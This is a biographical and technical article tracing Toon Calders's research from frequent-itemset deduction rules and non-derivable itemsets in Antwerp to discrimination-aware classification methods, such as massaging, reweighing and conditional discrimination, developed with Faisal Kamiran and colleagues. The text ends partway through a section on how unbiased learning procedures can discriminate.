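# Toon Calders: from pattern mining in Antwerp to discrimination-aware data mining

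## Education and itemset research at the University of Antwerp, 1999 to 2006

Toon Calders is a Belgian computer scientist at the University of Antwerp who works on data mining and on fairness in machine learning. He began with a mathematical question about counting. If we know how many records in a database have one feature and how many have another, what follows about the number that have both? Around 2008, by then at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands, he and his doctoral student Faisal Kamiran became some of the first researchers to build prediction models that do not repeat the discrimination in the data they learn from. His career is interesting mainly because it covers nearly the whole history of that subject, and because he went from optimising a measure of fairness to arguing that this is not enough.

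Data mining uses algorithms to find patterns in large collections of data or to build predictive models from them. Calders's Antwerp work was almost all about patterns. The later fairness work concerns predictive models, particularly classifiers. A classifier learns from labeled cases, such as past job applicants marked "hire" or "reject", and then assigns a label to a new applicant.

The standard example of a pattern comes from a supermarket, where each record is one customer's basket. An itemset is any set of products, and its support is the number of baskets that contain all of them. If 6 customers bought both bread and butter, the itemset {bread, butter} has support 6. An itemset is frequent if its support reaches a threshold that the user picks. Calders and Goethals point out in *Non-Derivable Itemset Mining* that the items can also be symptoms or personal characteristics. Many other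 data mining methods start from a list of frequent itemsets, and the best known is the mining of association rules ("people who buy bread and butter often buy milk").

### Studies and collaborators

According to his page at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, where he later worked, Calders earned a diploma in mathematics at the University of Antwerp in 1999 and a doctorate in computer science in May 2003, then held a postdoctoral position there until September 2006. He did his doctoral and postdoctoral work in the database group ADReM (Advanced Database Research and Modelling), and signed his early papers as a research assistant of the Flemish science fund, the FWO.

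Calders's doctoral advisor was Jan Paredaens, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Toon Calders* entry. Paredaens was a professor of databases at Antwerp who helped found the International Conference on Database Theory. Dagstuhl's *The Belgian School of Database Theory* (2012), the announcement of a meeting in the year he retired, credits him with founding that school. This background probably explains much about the kind of data mining Calders did. The University of Antwerp still lists the project that ran through Calders's doctoral years. In its abstract, he complained that much research in the field was ad hoc and set out to extend the field's theory instead.

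Bart Goethals became Calders's main co-author. Goethals was at the University of Limburg, also in Belgium, when their first joint paper appeared in 2002, and he later moved to Antwerp. The *Toon Calders* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists their joint publications from 2002 to 2023.

### Too many itemsets

A shop with 1,000 products has 2^1000 possible itemsets, so no program can check them one by one. The classic algorithm, Apriori, avoids checking them all by using the fact that adding an item to an itemset can never raise its support. For example, every basket that contains bread, butter and milk also contains bread and butter. If an itemset is infrequent, Apriori can therefore ignore every larger itemset that contains it.

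That helps with the search but does not reduce the number of results. The same observation also implies that if an itemset of 20 items is frequent, so are all its subsets, of which there are more than a million. When the threshold is low, or many features in the data occur together, the list of frequent itemsets becomes too long to compute or read. A faster algorithm does not solve this, since it still has to write out the whole list.

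A condensed representation is a smaller collection of itemsets from which one can recover all the frequent ones and their supports. If 10 records contain a, and 10 records contain a, b and c together, then the support of {a, b} must also be 10, because it lies between the two, so it need not be stored. Several research groups had proposed such representations by 2002. The best known keeps only the closed itemsets, those to which one cannot add an item without lowering the support.

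### What known supports imply

Calders's thesis, *Axiomatization and deduction rules for the frequency of itemsets* (2003), addresses two more general questions behind such examples: which combinations of supports can occur together in a real dataset, and what known supports imply about an unknown one.

The "axiomatization" in the title goes back to *Axiomatization of Frequent Sets* (2001), in which Calders and his advisor, Paredaens, studied collections of statements of the form "this itemset occurs in at least this fraction of the records". They called a collection complete if it contains everything it logically implies. For example, if a occurs in at least 60% of records and b in at least 70%, the two must occur together in at least 30%, so a collection that lists the first two facts but gives a lower figure for {a, b} is incomplete. They found a set of axioms that characterises the complete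 collections, and showed that every collection has exactly one completion. The completion is the most a mining algorithm can deduce between two rounds of counting.

The "deduction rules" give upper as well as lower bounds, and they come from the inclusion-exclusion principle, the school rule for counting overlapping groups without counting anyone twice. Take three items and write supp(ab) for the support of {a, b}. How many records contain a but neither b nor c? Start with supp(a), subtract the records that also contain b and those that also contain c, and add back the records with all three, which we have now subtracted twice:

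supp(a) − supp(ab) − supp(ac) + supp(abc)

This is a number of records, so it cannot be negative. Moving the terms around gives a lower bound:

supp(abc) ≥ supp(ab) + supp(ac) − supp(a)

Now do the same for the records that contain none of the three items. With n records in total, their number is n − supp(a) − supp(b) − supp(c) + supp(ab) + supp(ac) + supp(bc) − supp(abc). This can't be negative either, which gives an upper bound:

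supp(abc) ≤ supp(ab) + supp(ac) + supp(bc) − supp(a) − supp(b) − supp(c) + n

Each of three items is either present in a record or absent from it, which gives eight combinations, and each combination yields one rule. Here are the eight rules for a database of 10 records in which supp(a) = 7, supp(b) = 9, supp(c) = 6, supp(ab) = 6, supp(ac) = 4 and supp(bc) = 5.

| Records whose number cannot be negative | Rule for supp(abc) | Value |
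|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | at least 0 | ≥ 0 |
| a and b, not c | at most supp(ab) | ≤ 6 |
| a and c, not b | at most supp(ac) | ≤ 4 |
| b and c, not a | at most supp(bc) | ≤ 5 |
| only a | at least supp(ab) + supp(ac) − supp(a) | ≥ 3 |
| only b | at least supp(ab) + supp(bc) − supp(b) | ≥ 2 |
| only c | at least supp(ac) + supp(bc) − supp(c) | ≥ 3 |
| none of the three | at most supp(ab) + supp(ac) + supp(bc) − supp(a) − supp(b) − supp(c) + n | ≤ 3 |

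The best lower and upper bounds are both 3, so we know without looking at the database again that exactly 3 records contain all three items. Apriori's observation alone would have given only an upper bound of 4.

An itemset like this one, whose support follows exactly from the supports of its subsets, is called derivable, and all others are non-derivable. As a non-derivable example, Calders and Goethals use 7 records in which each item has support 4 and each pair has support 2. The rules then allow supp(abc) to be either 0 or 1. It is 1 in a database with one record for each of the seven non-empty combinations of a, b and c, and 0 in a database that has each pair twice and one empty record.

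Calders proved that this holds in general. If we know the supports of all smaller subsets, the interval can't be narrowed further, because every whole number in it is the itemset's support in some database with those supports. Every rule is also needed, since for each one there is a database where it alone gives the best bound.

Calders and Goethals acknowledge that these bounds were not entirely new. Melkman and Shimony had implicitly proved in 1997 that the rules are complete and that none is superfluous, and the statistician Dobra had derived very similar bounds for tables of official statistics. The Antwerp work added a use for the bounds in mining, which was to find every derivable itemset in a database and leave it out.

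### Mining only the non-derivable itemsets

Calders and Goethals first published the method in *Mining All Non-Derivable Frequent Itemsets*, a 2002 conference paper. It relies on the fact that adding an item to an itemset at least halves the width of the interval between the bounds. For a single item the interval runs from 0 to n, so after enough halvings the width reaches zero, and every larger itemset is derivable. In a database of 32,562 records this happens at 16 items at the latest. The halving also means that every itemset containing a derivable itemset is itself derivable, so the algorithm can discard whole branches of the search.

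The algorithm works level by level, as Apriori does:

1. Count the support of every single item, and keep the frequent ones.
2. Combine the kept itemsets into candidates that are one item larger.
3. Compute the bounds for each candidate. If they coincide, the candidate is derivable, so drop it.
4. Count the remaining candidates in one pass over the database, store the frequent ones, and return to step 2 until no candidates are left.

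If an itemset's count equals one of its own bounds, every itemset that contains it is derivable, so the algorithm need not build on it. In the ten-record example, the bounds put supp(ab) at 6 or 7 before counting. The count is 6, the lower bound, so no record lacks both a and b, and the algorithm never generates {a, b, c}. With a threshold of 3, it counts and stores six itemsets, and a user can calculate the count of the seventh afterwards.

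Calders and Goethals tested this on purchases from a Belgian retailer, click data from a web shop, and census data with 32,562 records. The results were very similar, so they reported only those for the census. The average width of the interval was 32,562 for single items and 377 for pairs, and it continued to fall exponentially for larger itemsets. With the threshold at 0.1% of the records, the data held 990,097 frequent itemsets, of which 162,821, or about one in six, were non-derivable.

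An itemset of k items has 2^k rules, which can take a long time to evaluate, so Calders and Goethals tested using only the simpler ones. They defined a rule's depth as the difference in size between the full itemset and the smallest itemset in the rule. On the census data, depths 1 and 2 gave most of the benefit, depth 2 was the fastest setting, and going beyond depth 4 changed nothing. Leaving out deeper rules can mean more counting. In the ten-record example, the decisive upper bound comes from a rule of depth 3, and without it the interval would be 3 to 4 and the algorithm would have to count {a, b, c}. With the depth limited to 3 or less, finding the non-derivable itemsets and then calculating all the others still took less time than running Apriori.

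The longer journal version of 2007 reports tests on six datasets, with more mixed results. On dense data, where records share many features, the gain was large even at high thresholds. On sparse data with a high threshold, there was little to leave out, and the new algorithm was sometimes slightly slower than Apriori. On one very sparse set of web clicks, the collection of closed itemsets was clearly smaller. Calders and Goethals acknowledge that faster algorithms than Apriori existed by then. They still compared against Apriori because their program was a modification of it, so any difference in speed came from the deduction rules. This is a fair way to measure the rules, though it doesn't establish that the method was the fastest available.

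Taneli Mielikäinen's *Summarization Techniques for Pattern Collections in Data Mining* (2005), a doctoral thesis at the University of Helsinki, treats non-derivable itemsets as the culmination of this line of work and notes that they need no extra assumption about the itemsets left out. Calders later wrote, in the abstract of his invited lecture *Recent Developments in Pattern Mining* (2012), that both closed and non-derivable itemsets still leave too many results, many of them redundant. A list of 162,821 itemsets is indeed too long for anyone to read. The method removes itemsets whose support can be calculated from the supports of their subsets, but those that remain may still be uninteresting.

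### When the known supports are incomplete

The deduction rules need the supports of all the subsets. A level-by-level algorithm always has them, but the problem is harder when only some supports, or only rough ranges, are known. Calders (2004) studied this general case under the name FREQSAT in *Computational complexity of itemset frequency satisfiability*. Given a list of itemsets with an interval for each, the problem is to decide whether a database exists in which every itemset's frequency falls inside its interval.

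Contradictions can be hard to spot because they may appear only when one considers several constraints together. Suppose items a, b and c each occur in half of the records, and no two ever occur together. Any two of these items can meet these conditions, with one in half of the records and the other in the remaining half. But all three would need one and a half times as many records as there are.

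FREQSAT is NP-complete. It is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the input. The journal version, *Itemset frequency satisfiability* (2008), shows that, under the same condition, no efficient algorithm can find or even approximate the best interval for an unknown itemset in general. It also shows that no set of axioms can capture all the implications if each axiom may draw on only a fixed number of constraints. This last result limits the programme that Calders had begun with Paredaens, although reasoning from supports is still manageable when the supports of all the subsets are known.

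### Databases and privacy

Two further projects from these years concerned how people use data mining. The first, "Database support for interactive data mining", ran from October 2003 to September 2006, almost exactly the same period as Calders's postdoctoral position.

Data miners at the time typically exported data to a separate program, ran an algorithm there and got back a file of results. Calders wanted to know how a database system could represent such results and let users query them in the same language as the data. A successor project, on the foundations of inductive databases, ran from 2006 to 2009. An inductive database stores patterns next to the data they come from, so that a user can ask, for example, for all frequent itemsets that contain a certain product. In 2006, Calders, Goethals and Adriana Prado, a doctoral student the two men supervised together, published a first paper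 on building this into ordinary relational databases.

The second project, from 2005 to 2007, was about privacy, and the earlier mathematics applies to it almost directly. Statistical offices often publish totals and keep the individual records secret, but the totals can still reveal information about individuals. Suppose that the ten records above describe patients, and that a, b and c are diagnoses. If a hospital releases only the number of patients, the total for each diagnosis and the total for each pair, it also discloses that exactly 3 patients have all three. Worse, it discloses that the number of patients with only a is 7 − 6 − 4 + 3 = 0, so anyone who knows that a neighbour has diagnosis a can conclude that the neighbour has b or c as well.

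According to its abstract on the University of Antwerp list, the project aimed to assess how much private information a data mining operation reveals. Calders expected that methods that catch every possible disclosure would take too long to compute, which fits the FREQSAT result of the year before, so he also planned to develop rougher, heuristic methods. It is the first project on that list about what data mining can do to the people in the data. It predates his research on discrimination and deals with a different harm, since it concerns what an outsider can find out about a person rather than how a model treats that person.

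## Eindhoven and the first classifiers without discrimination, 2006 to 2012

In October 2006 Calders became an assistant professor in the Information Systems group at Eindhoven University of Technology, where he stayed until November 2012. He continued to work on pattern mining and took up stream mining, which deals with records that arrive continuously and an algorithm can't store in full. He chaired BNAIC 2009, the Benelux artificial intelligence conference, and EDM 2011, a conference on educational data mining.

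According to his VideoLectures biography, Calders was the day-to-day adviser of Faisal Kamiran from February 2008. Kamiran had come to Eindhoven with a master's degree from the University of Central Punjab in Lahore, and received his doctorate in October 2011 with Calders and Paul De Bra as supervisors. In Eindhoven University of Technology's *Why ethics should be integral part of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Mykola Pechenizkiy, an Eindhoven colleague who co-wrote several of the papers, calls Kamiran's thesis the first on fairness-aware machine learning.

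### Finding discrimination and preventing it

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini published on discrimination in data mining before Calders and Kamiran did. In *Discrimination aware data mining* (2008), they studied which of the rules that algorithms extract from databases discriminate when used for decisions such as approving credit. They showed that deleting attributes such as ethnicity is not enough if someone has background knowledge. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of the 100 applicants from one district, and we know from a census that 90 of the 100 belong to an ethnic minority. Only 5 applicants got a loan, so the bank refused at least 85 of the 90, even though its own data don't include ethnicity. In Antwerp, Calders had studied the same kind of reasoning, from known counts to unknown ones.

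In *Classifying without discriminating*, Kamiran and Calders (2009) assumed that the training data were discriminatory and wanted to learn a classifier from them that did not discriminate in its predictions.

They presented this paper in Karachi on 17 and 18 February 2009. The University of Antwerp's library record must be mistaken in dating the conference to February 2008, which would probably make the paper older than the one by Pedreschi and colleagues. The same record gives 2009 as the year of publication, and Kamiran had only just started working with Calders in February 2008. DAI's *Fairness-aware AI*, a project page of the data and AI researchers at Eindhoven, dates the start of the work to 2008, which fits a paper in early 2009. So Pedreschi and colleagues were first to publish on the subject in general, and Kamiran and Calders were among the first, perhaps the first, to publish a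 method for learning a classifier without discrimination. The two men later described their work as the logical next step after detection.

### The discrimination score

Discrimination has to be measured before it can be removed. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) brought together the methods they had developed so far and explained them using ten fictitious job applicants. The last two columns of the table relate to methods described later in this section.

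| No. | Sex | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Outcome | Estimated chance of hiring | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | man | native | high school | board | hired | 98% | 0.75 |
| 2 | man | native | university | board | hired | 89% | 0.75 |
| 3 | man | native | high school | board | hired | 98% | 0.75 |
| 4 | man | non-native | high school | healthcare | hired | 69% | 0.75 |
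| 5 | man | non-native | university | healthcare | rejected | 30% | 2 |
| 6 | woman | non-native | university | education | rejected | 2% | 0.67 |
| 7 | woman | native | high school | education | rejected | 40% | 0.67 |
| 8 | woman | native | none | healthcare | hired | 76% | 1.5 |
| 9 | woman | non-native | university | education | rejected | 2% | 0.67 |
| 10 | woman | native | high school | board | hired | 93% | 1.5 |

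Sex is the sensitive attribute here, the one on which decisions should not depend. The discrimination score is the share of the favoured group that gets the good label minus the share of the deprived group that gets it. Four of the five men and two of the five women were hired, so the score is 4/5 − 2/5 = 40%. To score a classifier, one uses its predictions in place of the recorded outcomes.

Kamiran and Calders chose a difference because statisticians already compare two proportions this way when they test for discrimination, and because its size is easy to interpret. They acknowledge that a ratio or a measure from information theory would be just as defensible. Later authors call this measure the demographic parity difference, or sometimes the Calders-Verwer score.

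Discrimination-aware classification is the task of learning an accurate classifier with a low discrimination score from biased training data.

### Why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough

The obvious solution is to delete the column for sex before training. Kamiran and Calders tested this on four datasets with a decision tree, a classifier that sorts cases by checking their attributes in sequence. The table gives the discrimination score of the tree's predictions.

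| Dataset | Trained with the sensitive attribute | Trained without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch 2001 census | 34.91% | 17.92% | −16.99 |
| Communities and Crimes | 40.14% | 38.07% | −2.07 |
| German Credit | 11.09% | 9.32% | −1.77 |
| Census Income | 16.48% | 16.65% | +0.17 |

Deleting the sex attribute removed about half of the discrimination on the Dutch census, where the task was to predict who has a prestigious occupation. It removed none on Census Income, a set of American records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. This isn't surprising, since one of the remaining attributes records whether a person is a husband or a wife.

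The discrimination that remains is called the redlining effect, after the American banks that used to draw a red line on the map around areas where they would not invest, often areas with a particular racial make-up. Attributes other than location can also stand in for the sensitive one. In the German Credit data, for example, the sensitive attribute is age, and owning a house is a good predictor of it.

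Deleting the attributes that correlate most with the sensitive one, as well as the sensitive attribute itself, reduces discrimination but also removes information that the classifier needs to predict accurately. Kamiran and Calders compared their own methods against this baseline.

### Repairing the training data

Their first method, from the 2009 paper, was massaging, which changes some of the labels in the training data. It starts by training an ordinary classifier to estimate each person's chance of getting the good label. The example uses naive Bayes, which calculates how common each attribute value is among hired and among rejected applicants, then combines these figures as if the attributes were independent within each group.

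The method then picks the rejected women with the highest estimates and the hired men with the lowest, and swaps their labels in pairs. The number of pairs it needs is

discrimination score × number of women × number of men / total number of people

which is 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. The highest estimate among the rejected women is 40%, for applicant 7, and the lowest among the hired men is 69%, for applicant 4. After the swap, three of five men and three of five women count as hired, so the score is zero. The number of hired people is still six, which matters if, for example, a company has only six jobs to offer. A new classifier then learns from the corrected table. Massaging picks borderline cases because changing their labels should do the least damage to accuracy.

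Reweighing is less drastic than changing labels. It leaves the labels as they are and gives each person a weight that determines how much that person counts when the algorithm learns. The weight is the share of applicants who would be in the person's group, such as hired women, if sex and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual share. Half of the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants were hired, so we would expect 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the applicants to be hired women. Only 20% are, so each hired woman gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. The same calculation gives 0.67 for rejected women, 0.75 for hired men and 2 for the rejected man. With these weights, the two hired women count as three people and the three rejected women as two, the same totals as for hired and rejected men.

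For learning algorithms that can't handle weights, Kamiran and Calders proposed sampling, which duplicates some people and leaves out others until the four groups have the right sizes. Uniform sampling picks them at random, while preferential sampling picks those closest to the borderline, on the theory that discrimination is most likely to have decided their cases. In the example, preferential sampling would duplicate applicants 8 and 5 and drop applicants 7 and 4, the same two whose labels massaging would swap.

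In 2011 Ruggieri, Turini and their colleague Luong proposed a method similar to massaging. It finds people whose labels differ from those of similar people in the other group, and relabels until no such inconsistencies remain. Kamiran and Calders thought the resulting dataset was probably preferable from a legal point of view, since massaging changes only as many labels as needed to bring the overall score to zero. They were unsure whether the dataset would be suitable for training a classifier without discrimination.

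### The cost in accuracy

How much accuracy does one have to give up? Kamiran and Calders first answered this for a perfect classifier, one that reproduces every label in the data. If the number of good labels has to stay the same, the smallest possible loss is

accuracy lost = 2 × (share of women) × (share of men) × (discrimination removed)

The factor in the formula comes from swaps like the one in massaging, which reduce the score with the least loss of accuracy. Among n people, of whom w are women and m are men, each swap makes two predictions differ from the recorded labels, so accuracy falls by 2/n. The share of women with the good label rises by 1/w and the share of men with it falls by 1/m, so the score falls by 1/w + 1/m, which equals n/(wm). Dividing the loss of accuracy by the fall in the score gives the factor, 2wm/n².

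In the example, removing 40 points of discrimination lowers accuracy by 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 40 = 20 points, or two labels in ten. The loss is largest when the groups are the same size. In the Census Income data, about a third of the people are women and the labels have a discrimination score of 19.45%, so removing the discrimination would lower a perfect classifier's accuracy by about 8.6 points.

Real classifiers make mistakes, so changing one of their predictions sometimes corrects an error. If the predictions to change are chosen at random within each group, the expected loss is the same formula multiplied by (2 × accuracy − 1). Changing the predictions about which the classifier is least certain can reduce the loss further. But these calculations assume that one may use a person's sex when making the decision, which Kamiran and Calders wanted to avoid. They thought it contradictory to use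 sex to make decisions independent of sex, and worried that a company could be held liable for it. They therefore treated the results as a limit to approach.

A more basic problem is that the calculation takes the recorded labels as the truth. If the company rejected applicant 7 because she is a woman, a classifier that accepts her is right, but the formula counts this as an error. Kamiran and Calders acknowledge that when the labels come from a biased process, insisting on high accuracy "may be debatable". They used accuracy anyway because the alternative is to assume who received the wrong label, and any such assumption would favour the algorithms built on it.

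In other cases the labels are correct. They give the example of a bank that can't observe whether a client's family would help with the mortgage if the client lost their job. If such help is more common in some ethnic groups, ethnicity predicts who will repay, and a bank that ignores it predicts less accurately. Using ethnicity is still illegal. The loss of accuracy is real here, while in the hiring case it may be partly or wholly an illusion.

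### Tests on census data

Kamiran and Calders tested all 25 combinations of five versions of their methods and five learning algorithms. They used 10-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, and repeating this until each part had served as the test. They repaired only the training parts and kept the original labels in the test parts, so that a method could not score well merely by changing the data used to judge it.

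On Census Income, preferential sampling cut a decision tree's discrimination score from 16.48% to 3.32%, while its accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. The formula for random changes predicts a larger loss of roughly 3 to 4 points, depending on whether the number of good labels has to stay the same. The comparison is rough because the method trains a new tree instead of changing the old one's predictions. A classifier that labels everyone "low income" would be right about 76% of the time on these data, with a discrimination score of zero, so the new tree kept most of the original's accuracy gain over this trivial solution.

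In that run the tree could use sex when making predictions, which broke the rule Kamiran and Calders had set themselves. This seems to have made little difference. In the book chapter *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2013) report that discrimination fell from 16.65% to 3.32% for trees without access to sex, while accuracy fell from 86.01% to 84.44%. They also tested a nearest-neighbour classifier that gives each person the most common label among the seven most similar people. Preferential sampling reduced its discrimination from 17.93% to 0.11%, again without using sex for predictions.

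Almost all the combinations did better than deleting correlated attributes, and massaging and preferential sampling generally did best. However, repairing the training data guarantees nothing about the final classifier. The repair carries over better to what Kamiran and Calders call unstable learners, which react strongly to small changes in the data, as decision trees do. They checked this by varying the number of neighbours in the nearest-neighbour classifier from 1 to 19. With more neighbours, the classifier became more stable, and both its accuracy and its discrimination score rose.

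All of these methods require data on people's sex during training, even if the finished classifier does not take it as input. In the 2021 interview, Pechenizkiy listed the need for sensitive information to learn an unbiased model among the paradoxes of the field.

### Changing the model instead of the data

In 2010 Calders also published two ways of changing the classifier itself, the first with Sicco Verwer. *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (Calders and Verwer, 2010) starts from the same simple classifier that massaging used for its estimates. One approach adjusts the probability of a positive decision. Another trains separate models for men and women and then balances them. Each model's data covers only one sex, so no other attribute can serve as a substitute for sex within that model.

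The remaining and most ambitious approach assumes that everyone has an unbiased label that we can't see, and that discrimination distorted it to produce the recorded label. An algorithm called expectation maximization alternates between estimating the hidden labels and refitting the model to them. This directly addresses the problem that the recorded labels may be wrong, but it requires an assumption about how the discrimination came about, and no one can check the hidden labels in real data.

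On Census Income, the best naive Bayes result was clearly less accurate than the repaired-data methods at similarly low levels of discrimination. The paper still won a Test of Time Award in 2020. In TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020), the award chairs call it "visionary" and ahead of the current trend. Pechenizkiy recalls that few people could see the relevance of such work in 2010.

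The second approach was for decision trees. An ordinary algorithm builds a tree by choosing, at each step, the question that best separates the good labels from the bad. It can measure this with the Gini index, the chance that two random draws from the same branch have different labels, averaged over the branches. A lower index means better separation. In *Discrimination Aware Decision Tree Learning*, Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2010) added the requirement that the question also separate men from women as little as possible.

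For the ten applicants, the index before any question is 0.48 for the outcome and 0.50 for sex. The best first question for an ordinary tree is whether the job is in education, which lowers the index for the outcome to 0.17. But all three applicants for those jobs are women, so the index for sex also falls, to 0.29. Asking whether someone is native lowers the index for the outcome only to 0.32, but leaves the one for sex at 0.50, because each branch has as many men as women. If we subtract the reduction for sex from the reduction for the outcome, the question about being native scores higher, with 0.16 against 0.09 for the one about education.

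They also developed a way to correct a finished tree by changing the labels of its leaves, or end points. Each leaf gives the same label to everyone who reaches it. In the example from the 2013 chapter, a tree has a discrimination score of 20% and three leaves. Changing the first leaf would lower accuracy by 40 points and remove no discrimination. Changing the second would lower accuracy by 10 points and discrimination by 10, and changing the third would lower accuracy by 30 and discrimination by 10. The algorithm therefore changes the second leaf first and continues in this way until the score is low enough.

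Kamiran and colleagues were surprised that the new way of choosing questions did little by itself, and they could not yet explain why. Relabeling the leaves brought the score on Census Income down to 0% with reasonably high accuracy. Unlike repairing the data, relabeling can continue until the score on a validation set reaches the target, but it works only for decision trees.

All these methods are also limited to protecting one attribute, as the question about ethnicity shows. A tree that treats men and women equally because it uses ethnicity instead is hardly an improvement. Kamiran and colleagues warn that removing discrimination by sex may introduce discrimination by age, and Kamiran and Calders point out that black women may be at a disadvantage where white women are not. The methods also treat any difference between the groups as discrimination, even if a legitimate attribute such as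 education explains it. Calders and his colleagues were already working on this second problem before he left Eindhoven.

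## Work with lawyers and insurers, and the moves to Brussels and back to Antwerp, 2010 to 2019

In Eindhoven, Calders and Kamiran developed methods to bring a discrimination score to zero, but groups can differ for reasons other than discrimination. If a university admits men and women to each programme at the same rate, but women are more likely than men to apply to the programme hardest to get into, it will admit a smaller share of women overall without treating anyone differently because of their sex.

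The best-known real case is the University of California, Berkeley, which in 1973 admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. Statisticians who compared men and women within departments found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women. Women had tended to apply to departments that were hard for anyone to get into.

Calders and Kamiran took up this problem with Indrė Žliobaitė, a researcher at Bournemouth University in England. In *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011) split the discrimination score into two parts:

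total difference = explainable discrimination + bad discrimination

Explainable discrimination is the part that a legitimate attribute, such as the choice of programme, accounts for. Only the rest, which they call bad discrimination, needs to be removed.

### Splitting the difference between groups

Their example is a fictional university with two programmes and 2,000 applicants. The last row of the table shows how many people the university would have admitted without a bias against women.

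| | Medicine, women | Medicine, men | Computer science, women | Computer science, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Admitted | 120 (15%) | 50 (25%) | 70 (35%) | 360 (45%) |
| Admitted without bias | 160 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (40%) | 320 (40%) |

The university admitted 41% of the men and 19% of the women, a difference of 22 points. To find out how much of this the choice of programme explains, Žliobaitė and her co-authors estimate the rate at which each programme would have admitted people if it had treated men and women equally. They average the men's and women's rates, which gives 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. At these rates the university would have admitted 36% of the men and 24% of the women. So 12 of the 22 points are explainable and the other 10 are bad discrimination, which matches the 10-point gap within each programme.

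In general, the explainable part is the sum, over all programmes, of

(share of men who chose it − share of women who chose it) × corrected admission rate

which here is (0.2 − 0.8) × 20% + (0.8 − 0.2) × 40% = 12%.

Using each programme's actual admission rate, 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science, would understate the discrimination. Medicine's rate is low partly because most of its applicants were women, and the university discriminated against women. With the actual rates, the explainable part would grow to 15.6 points and the bad part would shrink to 6.4, because some of the discrimination would be attributed to the choice of programme. Averaging the men's and women's rates within each programme follows from a simple model of discrimination. A decision maker scores every applicant on merit, then adds a fixed bonus for men and subtracts the same amount for women. If men and women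 are equally capable, the share of men who get in because of the bonus roughly equals the share of women who miss out because of the penalty. Žliobaitė and colleagues acknowledge that there is no unique way to find the correct rate.

Massaging, the relabeling method from 2009, overcorrects when it removes the whole difference. It would swap the labels of 110 pairs of men and women so that the university admits 30% of each group, but equal treatment within the programmes takes only 50 pairs. As long as medicine remains harder to get into, the university can reach equal totals only by favouring women over men in at least one programme. This is reverse discrimination, and the earlier methods produce it whenever part of the difference is explainable.

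The total can also hide discrimination. Suppose 800 of the women had applied for computer science and 800 of the men for medicine, with the same four admission rates as before. The university would then admit 31% of the women and 29% of the men, which looks like a slight advantage for women, although their admission rate in each programme is still 10 points lower than men's. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. The formula still gives 10 points of bad discrimination.

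### Which explanations count

To remove only the bad part, the three researchers adapted two of the earlier methods. Local massaging divides the training data by programme and changes the labels of borderline applicants within each one. In the example, it accepts 40 more women and 10 fewer men in medicine, and 10 more women and 40 fewer men in computer science. Local preferential sampling applies the earlier sampling method within each programme.

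They tested these methods with decision trees on 15,696 people from the Census Income data and 60,420 from the Dutch census, treating each of the other attributes in turn as the explanation. The original methods removed the whole difference on Census Income, as intended. But if one accepts marital status as an explanation, this overcorrected and left men at an unjustified disadvantage. The same happened on a smaller scale with age and working hours, and with education on the Dutch census.

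The local methods brought bad discrimination on Census Income close to zero, except for local massaging with "relationship" as the explanatory attribute. The methods did less well on the Dutch census, where few attributes correlate strongly with sex. Accuracy fell by 5% at most, measured against the original, biased labels.

The result depends heavily on which explanation one accepts. Race explains none of the difference between men and women in the Census Income data, since it is unrelated to sex. Relationship explains a lot of it, but two of its values are "husband" and "wife", so accepting it comes close to using sex to excuse discrimination by sex. Working hours are a more reasonable explanation, as the men worked 42.4 hours a week on average and the women 36.4. Žliobaitė and her co-authors don't think data can settle this, and leave the choice to the law or to experts in the field.

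To handle several legitimate explanations at once, the three researchers used an algorithm to group similar people and compared men and women within each group. Matching people exactly on every explanation would not work with enough attributes, because everyone would be unique. In this test, too, the original methods overcorrected and the local ones did not.

The method also assumes that any discrimination in the historical data came from decisions that used sex directly. If an employer gave women fewer hours because they were women, the formula would count the resulting difference in income as explained. This is probably the approach's main weakness, because many plausible explanations, such as education and occupation, may partly result from discrimination.

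### A project with legal scholars

Which explanations are legitimate is largely a legal question, and Calders was by then working with lawyers. In 2009 the Dutch research council NWO started a programme on responsible innovation, which brought engineers together with researchers in law and ethics. The programme funded a project by Calders and three legal scholars, Bart Custers and Bart Schermer of Leiden University and Tal Zarsky of the University of Haifa.

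The team wanted to find out how far one can build legal and ethical rules into data mining algorithms to prevent discrimination, as Custers (2013) explains in *Data Dilemmas in the Information Society*. It tested its ideas on data from police and justice departments. It planned to work from October 2009 to October 2010 but carried on because the results raised so many further questions.

All four also signed a 2011 vision statement, *Big Data Mining, Fairness and Privacy*, with eight other computer scientists and lawyers (Pedreschi, Calders et al., 2011). Its example is a model that predicts a disease from patients' records. A health service could use the model to plan a prevention campaign, and an insurer or mortgage lender could use it to turn people down. Building the model puts privacy at risk, while using it creates a risk of discrimination. The signatories argue that researchers have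 to deal with both problems together, partly because discovering discrimination requires sensitive data, and the people who provide it need protection.

The NWO project's panel of government and industry representatives suggested a book to explain the results to people without a technical background. Custers, Calders and colleagues edited the resulting book, *Discrimination and Privacy in the Information Society* (2013). Calders co-wrote five of its 19 chapters, including an introduction to data mining and the chapter on discrimination-free models described earlier.

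### How an unbiased procedure can discriminate

One of the five is *Why Unbiased Computational Processes Can Lead to Discriminative Decision Procedures*, by Calders and Žliobaitė (2013). They argue that a learning algorithm whose only aim is accuracy can still discriminate because it assumes that the future will resemble the past and that its data represent the population well. They use fictitious examples to show three ways these assumptions can fail.

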